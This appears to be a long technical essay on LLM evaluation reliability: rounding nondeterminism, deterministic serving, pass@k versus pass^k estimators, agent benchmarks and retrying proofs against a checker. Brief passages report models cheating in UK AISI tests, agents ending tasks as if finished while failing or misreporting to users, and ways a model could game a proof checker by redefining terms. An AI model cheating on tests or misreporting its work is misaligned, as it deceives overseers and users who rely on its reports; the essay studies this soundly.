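The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum, because it stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because it is more than halfway there. If the computer instead starts by adding 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again.

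Computing each logit involves very long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into blocks, adds up each block separately and then combines the partial results. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the processor splits the sums, and so the order of the additions. A user who sends the same prompt twice can get slightly different logits if the server is busier the second time.

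This explanation comes from Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but the load on the server varies, and users can neither see nor control it. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel computations finish. Horace He argues that this is not the main cause, because a typical pass through a model contains no operation whose result depends on that order (quoted in Willison, 2025). Zhang, Ding and colleagues list further causes, including the type and number of GPUs and the choice of serving software. These can differ between two laboratories even if each gets consistent results on its own machines.

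Tiny differences in logits only matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one set-up. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the two set-ups produced different words. Each later token depends on all the text before it, so from that point the model was continuing two different texts. A reasoning model that writes ten thousand tokens passes through many near-ties, and a different choice at any one of them can change the rest of the output.

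Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In the 16-bit format BF16, the AIME 2024 accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes short answers without extended reasoning. On MATH500, a larger benchmark, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Using the more precise 32-bit format FP32 for all arithmetic eliminated the reasoning model's variation on AIME and nearly eliminated it on MATH500.

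A standard deviation of 9 points is about the most that 30 independent attempts could produce. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 6.3 points on the same benchmark when they sampled from the same model with ten different seeds. Under greedy decoding, the variation came from rounding errors, which evaluators usually can't control the way they can control random draws. The set-ups differ too much to interpret the gap between 9.15 and 6.3, but there is no sign that greedy decoding made this model's score steadier.

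Hardware can shift results even when evaluators average over several seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Averages of ten seeds would usually differ by about half that by chance, so the hardware probably caused part of the gap.

Changes in wording are much more common than changes in outcome. At temperature zero, Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for all five seeds on 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 18%. The refusal labels differed between seeds on just 5% of requests for Llama and 9% for Qwen.

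### The price of identical output

Engineers can now make a model's output repeatable, though this makes the model run more slowly. Thinking Machines released versions of the basic operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and used them to run Qwen3-8B deterministically. Within two weeks, LMSYS built the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. By November 2025, vLLM (2025), a rival serving project, had applied it to reinforcement learning. Training there suffers if the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute different probabilities.

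*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines' method slows matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation, by about 20%. The method also works only within one type of GPU, because different generations of chip round numbers differently inside their fastest circuits.

Getting the same output on different chips is harder. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32. This makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, but the processor has to read twice as much data from memory at each step. Cooper and colleagues avoid the extra reading and also fix the order of every addition. On the three types of GPU they tested, the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, gave results identical to the last bit. Their system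 ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but that comparison doesn't show how much slower it is than ordinary serving. In principle, the other parts of the model can still give different results on different chips.

Cooper and colleagues also describe LLM-42, a compromise with less overhead. It generates text in the usual fast way, periodically checks the text against a deterministic recalculation and goes back to correct any mismatch. It does this extra work only for requests that need a repeatable answer.

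All of these methods require control over the serving software. Someone who uses a model through a company's interface gets repeatable output only if the company provides it.

### A repeatable answer can be a lucky one

If someone reran GPT-5.4's one successful attempt at Naskręcki's problem with the same sampling seed on a fully deterministic server, it would succeed every time, but the model would most likely still fail with a new seed.

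Greedy decoding on a deterministic server similarly makes $p$ either 0 or 1 for one exact prompt. Repeated runs then agree, but the result can still change with the wording of the prompt. If the model answers six of ten equally natural wordings of a question correctly, a user who picks one of the ten at random has a 60% chance of getting a right answer. The earlier experiment with "Please answer" shows how much a trivial change of wording can matter.

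Cooper and colleagues discovered the effect of an even smaller change by accident. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so the prompt changed when an evaluation ran past midnight. Up to 37.6% of the outputs changed as a result, whereas none would have changed if the date had stayed the same. This looked like a hardware fault at first. They had to hold the date constant to get comparable results, but the date changes every day for real users, and a model that gets arithmetic right only on certain dates is not reliable at arithmetic.

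Determinism can hide variation. If two versions of a prompt score 60% and 62%, rerunning them on a deterministic server will give the same scores. The 2-point gap may still be luck, because any edit to a prompt can change the model's output wherever its options are nearly tied. To find out, the evaluator has to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the seed, the wording or the numbers in the question. *VAR-MATH* (2025) varies the numbers. It turned 24 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 into templates with changeable values, which gave 126 questions. A model that solves an original problem but fails its variants lacks a dependable method for that kind of problem, even if it solves the original every time.

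Repeatability is still useful for other purposes. Cooper and colleagues mention software tests, which need to separate real changes from noise, and regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, which may have to reproduce an exact response for an audit. Repeatability also helps developers find out why a particular attempt failed.

### Variation from outside the model

An agent's environment can change the result even if the model does not, because commands can time out and tools can return results in a different order. Bjarnason and colleagues list tool execution and timing as possible causes of variation but do not measure them separately, so the spread they found at temperature zero combines rounding errors with any effects of the environment. Separating the two would require running a deterministic model in the live environment and an ordinary model in a frozen one.

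Graders are a better documented problem. Many evaluations now use a language model as the grader, which has its own temperature setting. Tamba examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code called the grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the grader ran at the provider's default temperature of 1. The verdicts on some borderline items changed between identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs, which is close to chance.

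Setting the grader's temperature to zero reduced the flips, but verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba forced the grader to take the most probable token. The same response can therefore pass a safety test one day and fail it the next. Because the seven items were selected for being borderline, they can't show how often verdicts flip in a typical evaluation.

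Larsen measured how often this happens with ordinary responses. When a model gave exactly the same text for all five seeds at temperature zero, any difference in the labels had to come from the grader, which ran at its default temperature. The grader gave inconsistent labels for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. So the grader accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen's behavior seemed to vary at temperature zero. The true number is probably higher, since this check covers only requests whose five responses matched exactly.

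Noise in individual verdicts can cancel out in an average or a ranking. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the averaged scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that the average error of a model marking 1,151 structured physics questions hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. A noisy grader may therefore be good enough to compare two models over hundreds of items but unreliable for deciding whether one surprising answer counts as a success.

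Changing the training seed changes the model itself. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), running the same fine-tuning procedure with three different seeds produced larger differences in score than any change to the data or method that the study tested. But all three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length.

Other results vary less between seeds. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI agents train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, under three training seeds. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, although one reached 6.9 on coding. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 14.7% to 48.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points over three seeds. That gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, but variation of this size can often obscure a small improvement.

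With so few seeds and such small benchmarks, readers can easily mistake sampling noise for an effect of training. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores of 41.7%, 45.8% and 49.2% for three versions of a small model that differ only in training seed. Each score averages eight attempts per problem, but the sampling error could still be up to about 3 points. The three versions' average scores across four competitions were much closer, ranging from 34.6% to 35.9%.

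Variation between training seeds matters when someone claims that a training method works, because another laboratory that follows the method will get a different model. It does not make a released model less predictable, because that model has already been trained.

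## How often do current systems repeat a success?

The measures pass@k (at least one success in $k$ attempts) and pass^k (success in all $k$ attempts) come from different kinds of work.

Pass@k spread through research on code generation, where automated tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave its standard estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Customer service often has no such test, and a wrong refund does harm even if another attempt would have got it right. Yao, Shinn and colleagues built *τ-bench* (2024) for this kind of work. An agent talks to a simulated customer under a company's policies and passes if the company's database ends up in the right state. Pass^k and its estimator come from that benchmark, as Milletarì and Kundu recount.

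Both estimators count groups of attempts. From $n$ attempts at an item, an evaluator can choose $\binom{n}{k}$ different groups of $k$. If $c$ attempts succeeded, $\binom{c}{k}$ of those groups contain only successes and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures. The estimates for the item are therefore

$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{pass}^{k}} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

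and the benchmark's score is their average over all items. Both are unbiased, which means that if evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value.

### Eight successes in ten attempts

Suppose a system succeeds at an item in 8 of 10 attempts, and an evaluator wants to estimate pass^8, the chance of 8 successes in a row. There are 45 ways to choose 8 of the 10 attempts, and only one includes no failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The simpler plug-in estimator raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives $0.8^8$, or 16.8%.

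The unbiased formula gives 2.2% because it draws 8 different attempts, so each success drawn leaves fewer for the next draw. The plug-in formula gives 16.8% because it in effect puts each attempt back before drawing again, so the same success can count more than once. Milletarì and Kundu point out that reusing an old attempt is no substitute for making a new one, and that the plug-in estimate is too high on average.

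The next table assumes that the true success rate is 80%, so the true pass^8 is 16.8%.

| Successes in 10 | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |

The unbiased estimates average 16.8%, but the only individual estimate close to that is the 20% from nine successes. The plug-in estimates average 29%. Both methods have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points because one more success or failure changes the estimate greatly. After 8 successes in 10 runs, an exact 95% interval for the success rate is 44% to 97%, so pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.2% to 82%.

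So neither number is very informative about a single item. Over hundreds of items, the noise largely cancels out and the unbiased average becomes useful, but the plug-in estimate is still biased upward.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of this kind on recent models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and personnel support at a consultancy. They gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at every task, or 10,140 attempts per model.

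In one of the bank tasks, an employee with read-only access to an internal admin panel asks for permission to make changes. The bank's policy requires a new access request when the access level changes. In one failed attempt, the agent looked up the policy, confirmed the employee's role and existing access, and then tried to grant the new level directly. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel, and the agent did not recover.

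After each attempt, a program compares the final database with the correct one, and the agent fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. On 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message. On the other 477, the program checks only the database, so an agent can pass while misreporting to the user what it did.

The table shows six of the models. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of each model's successful attempts that came from tasks it passed all 20 times.

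| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 as published | Tasks passed 20 of 20 | pass@20 | Successes on tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 47.5% | 79.09% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 25.2% | 91.12% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 16.2% | 86.79% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 45.6% | 71.01% | 78% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 13.4% | 93.89% | 23% |
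| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 7.5% | 89.35% | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed almost equally often, but Astra's results are much more consistent across runs. Astra passed 231 tasks every time and 147 never, with mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and 31 never, with mixed results on the other 408. Astra is close to model B from earlier, which always or never solves an item, while Kimi-K3 is closer to model A, which has the same chance on every item. If Astra completes a randomly chosen task once, it will probably complete that task again, whereas a single success by Kimi-K3 is much weaker evidence that it will succeed again.

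Consistency is a disadvantage when a model keeps failing the same tasks. Over 20 attempts, Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, while Astra solved only 71%. Which model is preferable depends on whether the user can try again and recognise a correct result.

Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimator because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with fewer than $k$ successes and so separates models poorly on hard tasks. With 20 attempts and $k = 20$, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed on all 20 attempts. The plug-in estimate can be much too high at this $k$. For a task with a true success rate of 90%, the true pass^20 is 12%, but the plug-in estimate averages 26%. Grok-4.3 has a published pass^20 of 0.72%, although it didn't pass any task on all 20 attempts.

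Claude Opus 5 seems to be an exception. Its published figure matches its share of perfect tasks to two decimal places, but even one task passed 16 to 19 times would have raised the plug-in figure above that share. Opus 5 probably had such tasks, since 160 of its tasks had mixed results, with 12 successes on average. Its drop from 66.50% to 47.53% therefore appears to use the stricter measure, while the other models' drops look smaller than they should. Correcting for this doesn't change the overall comparison. By the strict count, Opus 5 leads Astra by 2 points, which is within the margin of error, and both are far ahead of Kimi-K3.

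Even 20 successes in 20 attempts show only that a task's success rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Some of the tasks with perfect scores would surely have at least one failure in another 20 attempts.

Some failures also have causes other than the agent. Another language model plays the user, and its replies vary between attempts. Automatic checkers flagged 6% of its sampled replies as contradicting the task or adding an unsupported claim that mattered, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they examined. Li and colleagues also count system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts.

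Reliability also varies by type of work. Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of attempts at retail tasks and 50% of attempts at booking tasks. The gap was wider for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 69% of attempts in retail and 8% in car insurance, so its retail score was a poor guide to its performance in insurance.

### Making a possible success more frequent

Training can make a model succeed more often without enabling it to solve many new tasks. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train Qwen3.8-27B on separate business tasks. Its single-attempt success rate on the benchmark (pass@1) rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. But Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically significant difference between the original and trained versions in the share of tasks solved at least once in 5 or 20 attempts (pass@5 and pass@20). The training seems mainly to have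 made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

The average gain combines increases on some tasks with decreases on others. On the 104 bank tasks, where training helped most, the observed success rate rose on 69, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. With 20 attempts per task, many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

### Three attempts at code and office work

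Other benchmarks use fewer attempts but show similar gaps. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks that involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganising code. Each agent had three attempts at each task. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's coding program Codex, averaged 43.5% per attempt and passed 29.2% of the tasks all three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 31.6% and passed 14.4% all three times.

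For a given average success rate, pass^3 is lowest if the model is equally likely to pass every task, and highest if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. For GPT-5.4 in Codex, these limits are 8.2% (the cube of 0.435) and 43.5%. The measured 29.2% is well above the lower limit, so many of its successes are repeatable. About 67% of its successful attempts were on tasks it passed all three times, compared with 46% for Sonnet 4.6.

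The program around the model may affect its average and its consistency differently. GPT-5.4's average fell from 43.5% in Codex to 38.0% in a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, but its pass^3 hardly changed (28.9%). This may be because Codex helps on tasks the model solves only sometimes. That explanation is tentative, because the difference in averages is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

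Models also fail to repeat some successes when the temperature is zero. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) ran 14 models at that setting, three times per task, on work such as coordinating several online services and advising a simulated client. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.4% of these tasks at least once (pass@3) and 70.4% all three times. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82.9% and 57.8%, so pass@3 alone would not show that Gemini repeated its successes less often.

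### Failures that more attempts do not fix

When a system passes an item only some of the time, another attempt may help. Other failures are systematic, meaning the system keeps making the same mistake and its success rate on the item is at or near zero.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear examples. It tested 13 agents on 97 simulated projects in industrial quality control, with three attempts at each. Each project requires a sequence of statistical analyses, and some results make later analyses invalid. In one group of 18 tasks, a chart shows that a manufacturing process is unstable. The agent should then investigate the cause, not calculate a capability index. This index compares the variation in a process with the limits its product must meet, and it is meaningless if the process is unstable.

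Agents calculated the index anyway in 216 of the 234 first attempts at these tasks and completed the correct route in only 6. Eleven of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on this group. Eight of those, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, also had a pass@3 of zero, meaning each failed all 54 of its attempts. Fifty-four failures are still consistent with an average success rate of about 5%, but a user can hardly rely on retries at that rate.

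The agents often had the right information. In a related task on visually inspecting circuit boards, the inspectors' judgements were too inconsistent to support further analysis. All 13 agents calculated the inconsistency correctly but continued the analysis anyway. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its report that the inspection was unreliable, then presented the later calculations as merely descriptive.

Changing the instructions corrected some errors that repeated attempts did not. In a follow-up experiment with 32 tasks, Astra's three attempts led to the same verdict on 96% of the tasks, yet it made the right decision in only 21% of the cases where it should have stopped or changed course. When told that stopping at a failed check counts as completing the project, Astra made the right decision in 70% of those cases. But in cases where it should have continued, its correct decisions fell from 81% to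 70%. The same instruction did not help DeepSeek-v4-pro, which improved from 19% to 44% when the instructions stated the statistical rules instead.

So a systematic failure is specific to a model and its instructions, and it may disappear if the instructions change. Some of these failures also depend on strict grading. The automatic scorer counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Human experts reviewed 32 such failures and found that 17 of the reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an invalid action. In the other 15, the agent left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative.

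### What a 50% time horizon averages over

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, relates a model's success rate to task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. METR estimates both by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warns that its current tasks cannot measure longer horizons reliably.

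The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve each time a task's length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so reaching 80% means halving the length twice. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If the success rate fell more gradually, the 80% horizon would be even shorter.

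A 50% horizon of 16 hours describes a model's average success on tasks of that length. Its chance on a particular 16-hour task may be higher or lower, because length is only one of the things that make a task difficult. The model might always succeed at half of the 16-hour tasks and always fail the rest, as model B would. In that case, retrying a failed task would be pointless, and the model could be relied on to repeat any task it had completed once. The 80% horizon has the same ambiguity, because a model could reach it by failing the same fifth of the tasks every time and always completing the others.

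### Consistency is one part of reliability

Reliability involves more than repeated success under fixed conditions. According to Milletarì and Kundu's summary, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) divided it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that capability can increase without a comparable increase in reliability.

Pass^k mainly measures consistency, whereas robustness is whether a model still succeeds when conditions change. Ye and colleagues tested one such change by making simulated online services fail or respond slowly at random, with a probability of up to 60% for each call. Pass@3 hardly changed for the three models in their main experiment, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points, so the models could usually still complete a task, but less dependably. Claude Opus 4.6 coped best, but its pass^3 on service tasks still fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, while its pass@3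 fell only from about 81% to 77%.

Predictability depends partly on whether someone can tell when a system is likely to fail or has just failed. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something in the database and ended the conversation as if it had finished. In 67%, its last tool call had also returned no error. Someone who saw only the conversation would often mistake these attempts for successes.

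The safety dimension includes how much damage a failure does, which success rates don't measure. In 43% of the same failed attempts, the database contained a change that nobody had asked for. An agent scores zero whether it leaves a refund unpaid or refunds the wrong customer, but the second mistake may be much harder to undo.

The Thinkingbox results fit the finding that capability and reliability do not always improve together. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.4 and has a lower average on these tasks, but it succeeds on every run for far more of them. Both measures rose sharply from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. The comparison covers one set of tasks at one reasoning setting, so it cannot show a general trend.

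### How far the metrics can be trusted

A pass^k figure is hard to interpret unless $k$ is reported. As $k$ grows, pass^k falls towards the share of items on which the system never fails, while pass@k rises towards the share it can solve at all. If a system succeeds on an item 99% of the time, its pass^3 on that item is 97% and its pass^20 is 82%. At a 95% success rate, the figures are 86% and 36%. A system with a low pass^20 may still be dependable enough for many users.

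The choice of $k$ can also reverse a ranking. On the Thinkingbox tasks, GPT-5.4 leads Astra by 7 points at $k = 1$ but trails by 20 points at $k = 20$ under the strict count. No value of $k$ is inherently correct. A sensible choice would reflect how many successes in a row a user needs, but three is popular, probably because three attempts are affordable.

When graders award partial credit, the measured reliability depends on the pass mark. Ye and colleagues score each attempt from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.75 as a pass. A system that always scores 0.74 has a pass^3 of zero, while one that always scores 0.76 has a pass^3 of 100%, although they are equally consistent and almost equally good. Moving the mark between 0.70 and 0.80 changed the ranking of models only slightly, which supports the comparison between models, but a particular use may still need a different mark.

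Occasional errors by the grader reduce pass^k much more than pass@1. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct attempts, a perfect system gets 98% on pass@1 but only 67% on pass^20. Raghavendra and colleagues use a language model to grade each attempt against a checklist, and an attempt passes only if it satisfies every essential point. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of satisfied points, an attempt that satisfies all 15 essential points on a checklist fails about 14% of the time. Occasional connection failures, which Li and colleagues count against the model, also reduce pass^k much more than pass@1.

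Both metrics are usually calculated on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose a service works perfectly on half of all days and succeeds 60% of the time on the others, perhaps because heavy traffic causes errors. Its overall success rate is 80%. If a user makes one request on each of eight separate days, the chance that all eight succeed is 16.8%. If the user makes all eight on the same day, the chance is 51%, because every request succeeds on a good day. An evaluator who made every attempt on a single day would measure a success rate of either 100% or about 60%, depending on the day. Attempts can also affect one another if one changes a database that the next one uses, which is why Li and colleagues reset the database each time.

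Guessing can produce a high pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) when there are few possible answers. A blind guesser who picks afresh among four options has a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@5 of 76% and a pass@20 of 99.7%. With 1,000 possible answers, the guesser's pass@20 is only 2%, so a high pass@20 is evidence of ability. Guessing is much less likely to produce repeated success, and the four-option guesser's pass^3 (the chance that all three attempts succeed) is only 1.6%.

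An agent can pass even a complicated task by luck if the result depends on only a few choices. The quality-control projects of Peng and colleagues contain about three graded decisions each. Someone who flipped a coin for three two-way decisions would get them all right in one attempt out of eight, and so would succeed at least once in three attempts 33% of the time (pass@3). The 13 agents scored between 23% and 37% on this measure. But the coin-flipper would succeed in all three attempts only 0.2% of the time (pass^3), while the agents scored between 10% and 29%. Most of their successes were therefore not luck, which pass@3 alone could not have shown.

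## For which purposes is a single success enough?

A correct proof stays correct however many failed attempts came before it. Someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, or needs a program that passes its tests, needs only one success, and the model's success rate affects only how many attempts the search is likely to take. Other people can then use the result without running the model. Quanta Magazine describes one AI result in mathematics that led within days to solutions of other important problems by related techniques. The result would have been just as useful if the model had found it once in a thousand attempts.

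A verified success also shows that the model, with its settings, tools and budget, can produce the result. The success is informative because it came within a feasible number of attempts, which would be very unlikely at a success rate of one in a trillion. Knowing only that $p$ is above zero tells us little, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. A model that samples from its full vocabulary therefore has some chance of writing any proof that fits within its output limit, as random typing does.

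The model must also have produced the result itself. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-5 had found papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the database of Erdős problems. That was evidence that GPT-5 could usefully search the literature, but not that it could solve open problems.

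### Two Erdős problems or five

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

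Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

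Both figures are correct, but they support different claims. The single-run score under fixed conditions, 2 of 68 (3%), estimates how often Astra would solve a problem of this kind for $300. The estimate is rough, with an exact 95% interval of 0.4% to 10% if the 68 problems were a random sample. The other figure, 5 of 68, counts the problems that Astra can solve at all. It is not a success rate, because the problems got different budgets and numbers of attempts. Epoch AI keeps 3% as the model's official score.

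The figure of two also depends on the budget limit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Astra also disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run. Epoch AI's software undercounted the spending because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. The solution turned out to have cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it exceeded the limit. The disproof is just as useful to mathematicians, since it still settles a question that Erdős first asked in 1931.

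The two problems in the official score are also the two that Astra solved every time. Six successes in six attempts support a success rate of at least 61%, and four in four support at least 47%, but these bounds are rough because the set-ups varied. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, so Astra was not just repeating one lucky idea. For problems 548 and 571, the evidence supports little more than the claim that Astra can solve them.

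Astra made between two and five complete attempts at each of 56 of the 63 problems it never solved, 172 attempts in total. These failures show little about any single problem, since a model with a 63% success rate would still fail three times in a row 5% of the time. Together, they show with 95% confidence that the average success rate on these 56 problems is below 1.7%.

The failed attempts also account for most of the cost. All the attempts cost over $220,000 together, but the 14 successful ones cost only about $4,600, or 2% of that. Someone who saw only the successes would badly underestimate how much it costs to solve a problem.

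Outside mathematicians and AI companies have since added to the list. According to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. The page separately lists solutions from the benchmark run, Epoch AI's other attempts and elsewhere. All 17 count as progress in mathematics, but the outside solutions reveal little about any model's success rate unless someone also reports the failed attempts.

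### Retrying until a checker accepts

With a checker that recognises a correct result, a rare success can become a dependable one. The probability that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and 90 give a 99% chance. A system that stops at the first success needs 20 attempts on average.

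| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance | Average until first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |

A system that combines the model with the checker and allows up to 90 attempts succeeds 99% of the time, although the model itself is no more reliable than before.

This works only if $p$ is 5% on the specific problem being attempted. If the model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others, like model B earlier, retrying does not help. Nobody knows whether 90 attempts would help on the 56 problems Astra failed to solve.

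The checker must also accept wrong answers very rarely, because every retry gives it another chance to do so. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong answers. On a problem that the model cannot solve at all, there is a 45% chance that the checker will accept at least one of 59 attempts. On a problem with $p = 0.05$, the first accepted answer is right only 84% of the time, no matter how many attempts it takes.

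When a model can solve only some of the problems it is given, retrying makes the accepted answers less trustworthy. Suppose it has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 10 problems and can never solve another 90. After one attempt at each problem, the same checker accepts about two wrong answers for every right one. If the system retries each problem until the checker accepts an answer or 59 attempts have failed, it ends up with about 8 right answers and 42 wrong ones, or five wrong for every right one. The ratio worsens because most of the solvable problems get an accepted answer early, while the checker keeps accepting wrong answers to the unsolvable ones.

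Wrong answers may also pass more often than a checker's designer expects, because models can cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A system that retries until an answer passes will tend to select such attempts.

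Epoch AI guards against this with Comparator, a proof checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles each submission in an isolated environment and accepts it only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture from a short list of permitted axioms. A model therefore can't pass by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or by assuming the result.

Even a perfect proof checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not capture what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom mention Erdős problem 741, which another team's agent disproved under one reading of "density" and proved under a second, while the problem remains open under a third.

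Strict checking can also miss correct arguments, because a model that finds one but cannot formalise it counts as having failed. An OpenAI model's disproof of a different Erdős conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI. The 3% score may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability.

### Voting when there is no checker

Many tasks have no such checker. If the answers are short enough to compare, a system can sample several and return the most common one. This majority vote helps only when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer.

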